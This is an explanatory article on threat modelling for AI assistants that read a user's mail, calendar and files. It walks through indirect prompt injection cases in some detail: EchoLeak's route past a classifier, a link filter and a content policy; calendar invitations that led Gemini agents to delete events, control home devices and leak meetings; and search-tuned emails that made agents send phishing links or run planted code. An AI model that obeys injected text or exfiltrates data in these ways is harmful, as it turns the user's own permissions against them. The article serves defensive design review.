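# Threat modelling before release for AI assistants that read a user's mail, documents and calendar

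## What is a threat model, and what changes when a language model reads a user's data?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what its builders will do about it. Teams write one while the design is still easy to change. The finished document usually contains a diagram of the system, a list of threats and a decision about each one. The method was developed for ordinary software, which can enforce a separation between commands and data. Teams now apply it to assistants in which a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time) reads a user's mail, documents and calendar and then acts on them. Most of what is new in the threat model arises because a language model has no built-in separation between commands and data.

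### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team starts with "What are we working on?" and normally answers with a drawing. It answers "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats. The standard answers to "What are we going to do about it?" are to reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" was at first a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found threats and had filed the bugs, and was later broadened to include whether the exercise was worth the effort.

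Shostack's advice to limit the scope of a threat model is sound for most software but fits mail assistants badly. He objects to the common rewording of the opening question as "What are we building?" because it pushes a team towards analysing the whole product, including parts it finished long ago and can no longer change easily. He is also wary of colleagues who keep widening the view to catch threats that appear only when several parts combine, because a wider view contains fewer things the team can fix. With a mail assistant, the new code may be small, but the mail service's old decision to accept messages from anyone becomes part of the new design, and the main threat appears only when parts combine.

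Every threat model uses the terms asset, attacker and trust boundary. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, defines an asset as anything an attacker would be interested in. A mail assistant's assets include the contents of the mailbox and the ability to send messages in the user's name. An attacker is best described by what they control, what they know and what they want. A trust boundary is a point where data from an untrusted party enters a trusted part of the system.

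A data-flow diagram shows these on one page. Teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University list its elements: external entities such as users, processes that handle data, stores that keep it, arrows for the flows between them, and trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol. The diagrams are easy to learn and widely used in industry, but threat analysis does not guarantee that every threat will be found, as Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*.

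To prompt answers to "What can go wrong?", many teams go round the diagram with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six categories that Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* defines roughly as follows:

- Spoofing: posing as another person or system
- Tampering: altering data without authorisation
- Repudiation: disowning an action one took
- Information disclosure: reading data without permission
- Denial of service: overwhelming the system
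- Elevation of privilege: holding permissions one should not have

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each threat category with the security property that guards against it, such as confidentiality for information disclosure and authorisation for elevation of privilege.

### One request, traced

Suppose an assistant prepares a morning briefing from a user's mail, calendar and shared files, and can also draft and send replies. By the time the user asks for the briefing, some of that data has already crossed a trust boundary. Overnight, strangers have sent mail, a supplier has sent a meeting invitation and someone outside the company has shared a document. The mailbox, calendar and file store accepted all of it because they are designed to accept items from outsiders.

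1. The request travels from the user's device to the assistant's servers. This is a trust boundary, and a login check guards it.
2. The assistant's code calls its connectors, the components that give it access to outside services such as the mailbox. Each connector uses the user's own permissions to fetch new messages, the day's events and recently shared files. Here the trust boundary lies between the assistant and each service, and the check is whether this user may read these items.
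3. The code places the fetched text in the model's context, meaning all the text the model processes at once. The product's standing instructions and the user's request are in there too. Words written by strangers have now crossed into the component that selects the next action.
4. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to do something such as search for an older thread or send a reply. The code carries it out with the user's permissions. Model output has crossed into the part of the system that can act, and whatever the tool returns goes back into the context, so this step can repeat many times.
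5. The app displays the briefing. If the display loads a remote image, or the user clicks a link, a request goes out to a server that anybody might own. A sent reply also leaves the assistant's environment. This trust boundary faces outwards, and data crosses it in the direction an attacker wants.

The trouble starts at the trust boundary in step 3. This boundary is easy to leave off the diagram because both ends of the arrow are on the company's own servers, no network link separates them, and nobody has to log in.

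Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attacker for a product very similar to the briefing assistant. In its scenario, an agent can retrieve and send email. The user has mentioned something private earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, and now asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker controls the contents of that one email and knows nothing about the conversation beforehand. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private details to an address the attacker owns, and fails if the agent only summarises the message. The exercise covers only the theft of information, so it is narrower than a full threat model for the briefing assistant, but it shows that an attacker may need to control only a single email.

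### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The name for this attack, indirect prompt injection, comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues described how an attacker could instead place instructions in content the model will read later, such as an email or a web page, and the model would follow them as if the user had given them. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service and on test applications built on GPT-4. They also listed email as a delivery route and sketched a case that matches the briefing assistant in outline, a personal assistant that reads messages, has access to personal data and sends mail accordingly.

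In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone who controls a page, file or email that the system may retrieve later. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this attacker an external-content adversary. Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone, usually the user, tries to make a model break its own safety rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection, because they see a chatbot saying something embarrassing as its vendor's problem.

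Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field such as the name box of a web form, and a vulnerable program pastes it into a query, which the database runs. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they fix the structure of the command first and supply the user's input separately, so the database treats that input as data whatever it contains.

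The fix for SQL injection depends on the database language having a grammar, so that a parser can separate the command from the data in it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with natural language, which has no such grammar, and notes that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A request from a stranger can take the same form as a request from the user's manager. For this reason David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the SQL comparison dangerous. He accepts that the two look alike, but worries that people who know SQL injection will expect the same fix to work, even though a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for instructions.

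Developers label the parts of a model's context, for example as the user's words or a tool's output, and train models to give these labels weight. The labels help, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from a passage's style, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

Whether the weakness is permanent is still debated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention in that family of models and does not estimate how often real attacks succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper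 from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself to separate instructions from data. A product team does not need to settle the question, because its product ships with a current model and no current method separates instructions from data reliably.

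The same position paper raises a difficulty that would remain even with perfect labelling, which is that users often want an assistant to follow instructions it finds in content. Someone who says "do what Priya asks in her email" has made Priya's text a legitimate source of instructions for that task. So the system needs a way to recognise retrieved text and a rule for when to obey it.

### The confused deputy

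Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code, and had given it permission to write in its own system directory so it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let any user choose a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

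The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem was that it held authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. A program like this, which an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf, is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use the user's token for the user's output and its own token for the statistics, and a user with no token for the billing file could not alter it.

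The briefing assistant is also a deputy. It acts with the user's authority while reading text from people who have none. Hardy's remedy does not transfer easily because it gives each file its own token, which requires a program with separate places for the two files. In the model's context, the user's request and the stranger's email form one sequence, and either may have shaped the resulting tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this rule would stop an assistant that had just read a stranger's email from opening the calendar or sending a reply. That would remove most of the product's functions,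 so these assistants are ordinarily designed with far fewer restrictions than the rule requires.

### What an ordinary review misses

Suppose a stranger's email leads the briefing assistant to find a contract in the file store and send its contents to an outside address. The usual checks all pass, because the user has logged in and has permission to read the contract in the file store and to send messages through the mail service. The logs show one legitimate account doing things that its owner is entitled to do.

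The attacker has only sent an email, which anyone can do. They have no account on the system, and they haven't stolen a password or exploited a bug in the mail server.

Standard guidance covers part of this. According to threat-modelling notes hosted by Tufts University, calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and data crossing one may need to be validated or blocked outright. Both access checks pass here, as explained above. Validation works well on a date field, where code can reject anything that is not a date, but any text is a valid email body. In David C's view, blocking known bad phrases does little because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. Blocking all mail from outsiders would work, but the briefing would then omit messages from customers.

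Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a general pattern in which harm arises from a combination of authorised actions, with no single action at fault. A reviewer who applies STRIDE to each data flow separately can therefore approve every one and still miss the attack. The attack does fit two STRIDE categories. It is elevation of privilege, because the outsider gains the use of permissions they do not hold, and it results in information disclosure. To find it, the reviewer has to ask whose text could have influenced each tool call and trace that text back through the model to the mailbox.

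*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes placing the model on the untrusted side of the diagram from the start, just as an operating system treats any program it runs as untrusted. Ordinary code then checks every action the model requests against a policy. The reviewer can assume that the model may output anything and ask what the rest of the system would allow.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a quicker test for one class of harm, data theft. The test is whether a system combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker could then place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the system to send private data out.

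The briefing assistant meets all three conditions from its first day of use. It reads private data in the user's mail, calendar and files. It also reads untrusted content there, since outsiders can write to each of these stores. Finally, it has outbound channels, which are any ways information can leave the assistant's environment. The most visible is its ability to send replies.

Shipping a version that drafts replies but cannot send them closes only one outbound channel. Willison counts anything that can make a web request, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, so the display in step 5 may still supply the missing ingredient. Willison (2025) observed in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same three ingredients.

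The test is useful in a design meeting because a team can apply it to a feature list before writing any code. But it doesn't cover attacks that steal no data. Greshake and colleagues also described injections that make a model give a false summary of someone's email. A message can make the assistant misreport what a colleague wrote, or leave a meeting out of the briefing, without using an outbound channel.

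## Why review before release, when flaws can be patched afterwards?

Several of the weaknesses behind EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that fits the lethal trifecta, were visible in the design. A product manager could still reasonably favour shipping first and repairing later, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the public heard of it, and customers did not have to install anything. But the researchers who discovered EchoLeak found similar flaws in the same product a year later.

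### EchoLeak: one email and four protections

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could reach it. The flaw later received the public identifier CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who cannot log in or query Copilot and can only send the victim a text email without malware. Later, the victim asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model follows the instructions in the email. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. When the victim's app requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. This is a zero-click attack, meaning that the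 victim only has to use the assistant as usual and never has to open the email.

The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email on its own at the time. Itay Ravia (2025) of Aim Labs, which discovered the attack, reports that it could leak the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details such as the user's name. The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email, but Aim Labs found a way to make that likely across many topics. An attacker would not need to do this with a briefing assistant, because it reads all the new mail every morning.

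The attack had to get past four protections. The first, an injection classifier, is a model that tries to detect malicious instructions in content, and it let the email through. Ravia explains that realistic training examples for such classifiers are scarce, and that a reader could easily take the instructions in this email as meant for its human recipient. A data-flow review could have shown that the classifier was the main protection between a stranger's text and the model, though not which message would get past it. The reviewers could then have asked what would happen when the classifier missed one.

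Copilot also removed outside links from the model's answer before the user saw it. The filter missed some link formats that the display accepted, so the attacker's link got through. A diagram would show only that there was a filter between the model and the display, and reviewers would probably have moved on. Finding the mismatch requires a code review, or a test that runs every link format the display accepts through the filter.

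If those two protections alone had failed, the victim would still have had to click a link. Automatic image loading removed that step. Copilot's link filter also checked images but missed them in the same way, and a browser requests an image as soon as it appears on the page. A data-flow review should catch this weakness, because a remote image is an outbound channel and here the model writes the image's address. The problem was also well known by 2025. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak he had already seen in a dozen products.

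The last barrier was the content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request was, and it passed the data on. Aim Labs had first found a similar service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but that route required the victim to accept an invitation. The list that Ravia reproduces has nearly thirty distinct entries, several of which cover every address under a domain. A review could have exposed this weakness, but only if the reviewers had traced the data into Microsoft's other services and checked whether each entry would fetch an address that someone else supplied. That work is tedious, but it would have been easier for Microsoft, which could ask the teams that run those services, than for outsiders, who had to find out by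 trial.

The attack also stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, as it normally would. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image. Citations written by the model are useful to readers, but they cannot serve as a security record because the attacker may have influenced the model.

None of these protections changed the underlying design choice to put a stranger's email and the company's internal files in the same context. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The briefing assistant's design includes the same choice, which a reviewer can see in step 3 of its traced request.

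### How long the flaws stayed open

Researchers reported a string of related flaws in 2025 and 2026. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations and emails, which the researchers shared with Google. The security company Varonis found three flaws that required the victim to click a link. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot, and SearchLeak affected the enterprise version. The data-security company Rubrik found ChatMate, which began with a document that the victim gave to Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak also found ReLeak, a set of three zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that begin with an email. The team is now called Cato AI Labs, after the networking company Cato Networks bought Aim Security.

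The dates vary in quality. Varonis gives its own dates for CoSnitch in *CoSnitch* (2026). For Reprompt, the report and repair dates come from The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, and the disclosure date comes from Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) gives the finder's account of that flaw but no date for the report to Microsoft.

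Sources disagree on when ChatMate was fixed. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026), a Japanese report of a briefing by the people who found the flaw, dates the server fix to April 2026, while Callahan (2026) dates the patch to June. The June date may reflect the public record of the flaw, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026) dates to 5 June. The table uses April.

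The three repair dates for ReLeak come from Cato's timeline, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine (2026). According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the finders reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, but the article does not give a date for each flaw. The intervals below are therefore the shortest and longest that the dates allow. A dash marks a date or interval without a firm source.

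| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Disclosed | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 3 to 5 months |
| Gemini invitation research | Before publication | – | August 2025 | – |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | 4 to 5½ months |
| SearchLeak | – | By 24 June 2026 | June 2026 | – |
| ChatMate | February 2026 | April 2026 | 5 June 2026 (record), August 2026 (conference talk) | 1 to 3 months |
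| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 7½ to 8½ months |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak, generated documents | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

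Users were exposed for longer than these intervals, because exposure begins when the vulnerable combination of features ships, not when a researcher reports it to the vendor. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had built Copilot into their work by mid-2024. If the weaknesses behind EchoLeak were already present then, users were exposed for about eleven months, and Microsoft knew of the flaw for only the last four.

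Bing is a second example. It was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak in June 2025. SearchLeak later sent data out through Bing, and so did the ReLeak image flaw that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, about seventeen months after the list was published. Bing may not have been usable this way in mid-2025, but the Teams failure was a good reason to check.

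### The case for settling the design early

Some of the choices behind these flaws are much harder to change once people use the product every day than they are during design. For a mail assistant, these include what it has permission to read, whether it retrieves outsiders' content automatically, and how the app displays what the model writes.

Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot's retrieval should never have mixed mail from external senders with internal documents and the user's question. They concede that Copilot might ignore relevant information if these were kept separate. Users will accept a briefing that handles outside mail separately as how the product works if it does so from launch, but if developers make the change a year later, a sales team that relies on the briefing to connect customers' emails with internal notes will experience it as a fault. Microsoft's repairs reportedly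 included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts, a milder measure than separating external mail from internal documents for everybody.

Permissions and display features are also hard to change after release. Narrowing an assistant's access breaks the routines of users who rely on it to search every folder. The team also cannot simply turn off images and clickable links in answers if other features rely on them. Nobody has published a figure for the cost of such reversals, so this part of the case rests on reasoning about how users and other features come to depend on a product.

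The recurrence of flaws after patching is better evidence for review before release. The EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks entered by different routes, and Reprompt affected a different version of Copilot, so The Next Web overstates the case when it writes that each bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish.

In both the EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks, an outsider emailed a Microsoft 365 Copilot user, the injection classifier missed the attack, and private data leaked without the user clicking anything. ReLeak used three separate outbound channels, so closing the channel EchoLeak had used did not protect users from it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato, which found ReLeak, as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that view, but an independent researcher reached a related result. Embrace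 The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain of data-theft flaws in Copilot, CVE-2026-24299, which the researcher had reported the year before and Microsoft has since patched.

Recurrence does not prove that an earlier review would have helped, however. Microsoft had built a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy into Copilot, so someone had evidently expected roughly this kind of attack. By June 2025 the company also had a public, step-by-step account of what had gone wrong, but ReLeak still followed. If a review had only added another filter, the outcome would probably have been much the same. To do better, reviewers have to be able to change what the assistant retrieves, what it may do and what the app will display.

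### The case for patching afterwards

A serious argument for releasing first is that the vendor can patch a hosted assistant for all its customers at once. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and CoSnitch there without requiring customers to do anything. By contrast, when customers install software themselves, attackers can study a patch and then attack everyone who has not yet applied it.

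There is no known victim either. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. Microsoft says there is no evidence that SearchLeak was used maliciously, Varonis has seen no such evidence for CoSnitch, and Cato knows of no customer that ReLeak affected. A long review, meanwhile, is sure to do some harm, because users go without a helpful product and the team learns nothing about how people really use it.

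Outside researchers also find flaws that a design review would almost certainly miss. ChatMate depended on a fault in the cloud software underneath Copilot, and Microsoft paid a bounty of $48,000 for the report. According to HeadTopics, Copilot's code sandbox, an isolated area for running programs, had no internet connection by design, but the machine it ran on did. A team reviewing a mail assistant would probably not include that machine in its diagram of the system.

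ReLeak also shows that documentation can be wrong. According to Punto Informatico, one of its flaws let code in the sandbox send data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A careful reviewer relying on that documentation would have left this data flow out of the diagram. The Cato researchers found the ReLeak flaws by having AI agents generate malicious prompts and test them against the running product, and a design review cannot replace that kind of testing.

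A server fix stops further theft, but it cannot recall data already stolen or a reply the assistant has already sent. It may not even end the attack for users already affected. CoSnitch could place an attacker's instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, and Varonis warns that they stay there until the user deletes them. Those instructions would outlast a patch to the route they came in by, unless the vendor also cleaned up stored memories.

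The absence of known victims is weaker evidence than it appears, because victims would have had little to notice. In the ChatMate demonstration, the user saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. Varonis says the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked the same on the network as any web page Copilot normally fetches. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak deserves more weight because the stolen data would have passed through the company's own Teams service, so it was well placed to look for traces. For the other flaws, a finder's statement that it is not aware of any abuse mainly reflects what that finder can see.

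Companies can get most of the benefit of bug bounties without a public launch. Before any customer's mailbox is connected, a company can pay outside researchers to attack a test version and can run the kind of automated search that Cato used. Attackers can run the same search after launch. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's article on ChatMate, Fiehler (2026) accepts that individual bugs can be patched but argues that the larger concern is the size of the attack surface (everything an attacker could try to reach) underneath them. Rubrik sells data security and has reason to stress this, but its finding that a single document led from the assistant to a fault in the underlying cloud software supports the argument.

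### Attempts in real mail

Patching after release would be much riskier if attackers were already sending ordinary users emails meant to manipulate their AI assistants. Some attackers do write emails for machines to read, but the documented cases mostly target the filters that decide whether a message is safe to deliver.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* (2025) describes a false invoice sent on 6 September 2025, with text hidden from human readers that instructed an AI scanner to treat the message as harmless. StrongestLayer, an email-security vendor, reported the message. In Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, another vendor, Sublime Security, describes a growing trend of such messages. Both companies gain if buyers worry about such mail, but a dated example of a real message is stronger evidence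 than a general warning.

A practitioner named Wescott told IT Brew that in a single week he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of phishing emails padded with hidden text, but added, "We did not see it work". The padding he described was harmless text meant to make the whole message look safe. It contained no commands, so these cases are not strictly indirect prompt injection, but they do show that criminals know software reads the mail too and are putting some effort into misleading it.

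Evidence about assistants themselves is thinner. Proofpoint, which sells email security, told IEEE Spectrum about messages with hidden instructions that an AI system with access to the inbox might follow. According to the article, the strategy is effective because an assistant can act on an email the moment it arrives and because AI agents take instructions literally. Both are sensible reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show how many attacks succeed. Proofpoint scans 3.5 billion emails a day, about a third of the world's total by the article's figures, so it is well placed to measure how often such messages appear. Publishing that rate, along with the share aimed at assistants, would provide better evidence than more examples.

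The attempts are real, but their success against mail assistants is undocumented, and nearly everyone who reports them sells a defence. This evidence is too weak to predict that criminals will steal from users in the first month after release, but it does undercut the assumption that only researchers would ever try. The target is also becoming more attractive, because a criminal who fools an assistant may get the contents of the mailbox, whereas fooling a filter only gets one message delivered.

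The case for reviewing before release rests more on the difficulty of changing the design later than on observed thefts. Patches and bounties work well for a filter that misreads a link or a flaw in a sandbox, but poorly for an assistant that reads email from any stranger alongside the company's contracts, because fixing that means removing a feature users rely on. A team that still prefers to ship and patch should at least decide before launch which features it would switch off for everyone as soon as a flaw is reported.

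## How can each data source carry an attacker's instructions?

EchoLeak entered through mail, but the briefing assistant also picks up text from calendars and shared files, and later features may add more. A data source is any store or feed whose content reaches the model. An injection vector is a data source, or a single field within one, through which an outsider can place instructions before the model. To build an inventory, a team can ask five things about every source:

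- Who can write to it?
- Does content arrive without the user's consent?
- Which fields reach the model?
- What ordinary request causes the assistant to read it?
- Does the system still know at that point where the text came from?

The last answer limits every later check, because code cannot treat a stranger's text differently once the record of who wrote it is lost.

### Mail

Anyone who has the user's address can put text in the mailbox without the user's consent, and the morning briefing reads it.

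The model usually receives an email's sender name, subject and body. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a test of attacks on a simulated mail assistant, assumes that an outsider controls all three. The attacker can choose a display name that looks like a colleague's, but cannot send mail from the user's own account or alter messages from real contacts. *Invitation Is All You Need!* used a subject line alone to make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject of a different email, so even an assistant that lists only senders and subjects is exposed.

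Quoted threads make it especially easy to lose track of who wrote what. When a colleague forwards a customer's message, the customer's words arrive in an email from the colleague. A stranger can also fabricate an earlier conversation, because quoted text is part of the message body and the mail server does not verify it. Attachments can also carry instructions if the connector extracts their text. The team should check again whether it does whenever someone adds support for a new file type.

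Users cannot reliably check a message by looking at it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injected text partly by whether a person can see it in a given view. A comment in a page's HTML, for example, is invisible in the browser but visible to anything that reads the code. An HTML email can hide text from the user in the same way, and the assistant receives that text if the connector passes on the email's source.

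The mailbox stores a sender address for each message, so the system can identify where the message as a whole came from. The address doesn't reliably identify who wrote any text quoted in the message, and the link between text and sender is lost once the model has merged ten messages into one summary.

### Why search does not protect a mailbox

The briefing covers all new mail, but users also ask about older messages, which the assistant finds by searching. A search passes the model only a few messages from perhaps years of mail, so a team might hope that it would almost never return a planted email.

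A careless attacker's text is unlikely to reach the model through search. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious text in eleven standard document collections and asked natural questions. The search never returned the text unless they had tuned it to the question. Many earlier experiments skipped the search step and assumed that the model had already received the malicious text, for instance because the user asked about the latest email.

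The kind of search they tested uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system scores each message by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the question's vector, and passes the highest-scoring messages to the model. In these tests it passed on five. Writing E for the embedding model, q for the question and p for the planted message, the planted message gets through when:

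similarity(E(q), E(p)) > the fifth-highest similarity among the genuine messages

This condition does not depend on who sent the message. An attacker who can predict a question can tune a text to score highly for it. Researchers did this with only ordinary access to the embedding model, for as little as $0.21 per question. On seven of the eleven collections, a single tuned item reached the top five results almost every time. On harder collections, it typically did so more than 80% of the time once the researchers lengthened the tuned part. Collections with millions of documents were no safer than small ones, but the attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question.

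The researchers then tried a real mailbox from the public Enron email corpus. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received messages, generated ten questions from that history, and planted one email for each question. The assistants often reworded a question before searching, but the tuned emails still reached the top five search results in 98% to 100% of cases.

The outcome then depended on the model and the task. With OpenAI's GPT-4o running as a single agent, the assistant sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of runs, but ran planted code in only 2% to 4%. When several agents shared the work, they ran planted code in 72% to 80% of runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would act. The retrieval result depends mainly on the embedding model, so a safer chat model would not change it much.

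The attacker does need some luck or knowledge, because text tuned on one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search used an OpenAI embedding model. The study did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results, and either might resist the attack better. It did test rewording the question, rejecting unnatural text and masking random words, but none of these defences held up well against an attacker who adapted.

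Search therefore reduces the number of planted emails that reach the model, but it doesn't stop a prepared attacker. It can also retrieve old emails, so a message that the user ignored in March can still reach the model in September if someone asks a question that matches it.

### Calendar

An outsider can write to a user's calendar by sending an invitation. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. *Invitation Is All You Need!* argues that most users probably keep the default, though it offers no measurements. It also notes Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. Even with that option, someone who has corresponded with the user before may count as known. If the assistant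 also reads mail, a stricter calendar setting gives less protection than it seems to, because the invitation email still reaches the mailbox.

According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini reads an event's title, time, attendees and description. The assistant needs these fields to answer questions about the day's schedule, and the invitation's sender fills in most of them.

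The invitation study describes 14 attack scenarios against three Gemini-powered assistants: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the user's email address and a way to share an invitation, email or document. The researchers group the scenarios into five classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects the current session. A user who asked about upcoming events got abusive text or an investment promotion.
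- **Long-term memory poisoning** leaves an instruction in the assistant's saved information. For this class the study relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.
- **Tool misuse** turns the agent that read the invitation against the user. The calendar agent deleted events or added new ones.
- **Automatic agent invocation** spreads to a different agent. Text from the calendar led the home-control agent to open windows, start a boiler and switch on lights.
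- **Automatic app invocation** spreads to other apps on an Android phone. The assistant started a Zoom video stream of the user, and in another case opened a browser and leaked the titles of six meetings.

The paper describes new demonstrations of eleven of the 14 scenarios. The other three are the memory scenario, phishing and a self-spreading worm, and the paper argues that the last two would follow from attacks it had already shown. Google's statement about the study calls the techniques "theoretical", but the researchers recorded attacks on working products, using their own accounts.

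Google had tried to contain this kind of spread by giving each agent its own private context and letting only a central orchestrator start other agents. But the calendar agent passed its output to the orchestrator, so the outsider's words reached it as part of an ordinary answer about the user's schedule. In several demonstrations, the harmful action came one turn later, after the user had replied to the assistant. The researchers describe the attack as between zero-click and one-click, because the user has to ask about mail or meetings first. Under the definition used here it is zero-click, since people ask such questions every day. The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Google has since added defences.

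In January 2026, the application-security company Miggo disclosed a related flaw in Gemini that let an attacker use the calendar both to deliver instructions and to extract data. The Hacker News reports that the attacker put the instructions in an invitation's description. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. Miggo says the attacker could see the new event in many company calendars, but doesn't say how many.

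Calendar privacy settings did not prevent the attack because they restrict what other people can see, and Gemini was reading with the user's own permissions. The new event then exposed the private details to someone outside those permissions. According to Dataconomy, Google's injection classifier missed the instructions because they looked innocuous, even though Google had added defences after the invitation research of August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as needing no user interaction, but the user does have to ask Gemini about their meetings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

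In the inventory, a calendar that the assistant can write to may also count as an outbound channel. An event that the assistant creates will normally appear under the user's name, so when the assistant next reads it, an outsider's text may look like the user's own.

### Shared documents and chat

A shared document's owner, anyone with editing rights and often anyone who can comment can write to it. An outsider can also create a file and share it with the user, and in many systems it then appears in the user's list of shared files even if the user does nothing.

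A document's file name reaches the model even if the assistant only lists recent files. On the invitation study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list document titles, event titles and email subjects as the three fields they could exploit. The paper is less clear about how much they tested documents. Its summary table lists a Google document as the entry point for four scenarios, but its text says the demonstrations in the first class used calendar invitations. The evidence for documents is therefore weaker than for invitations.

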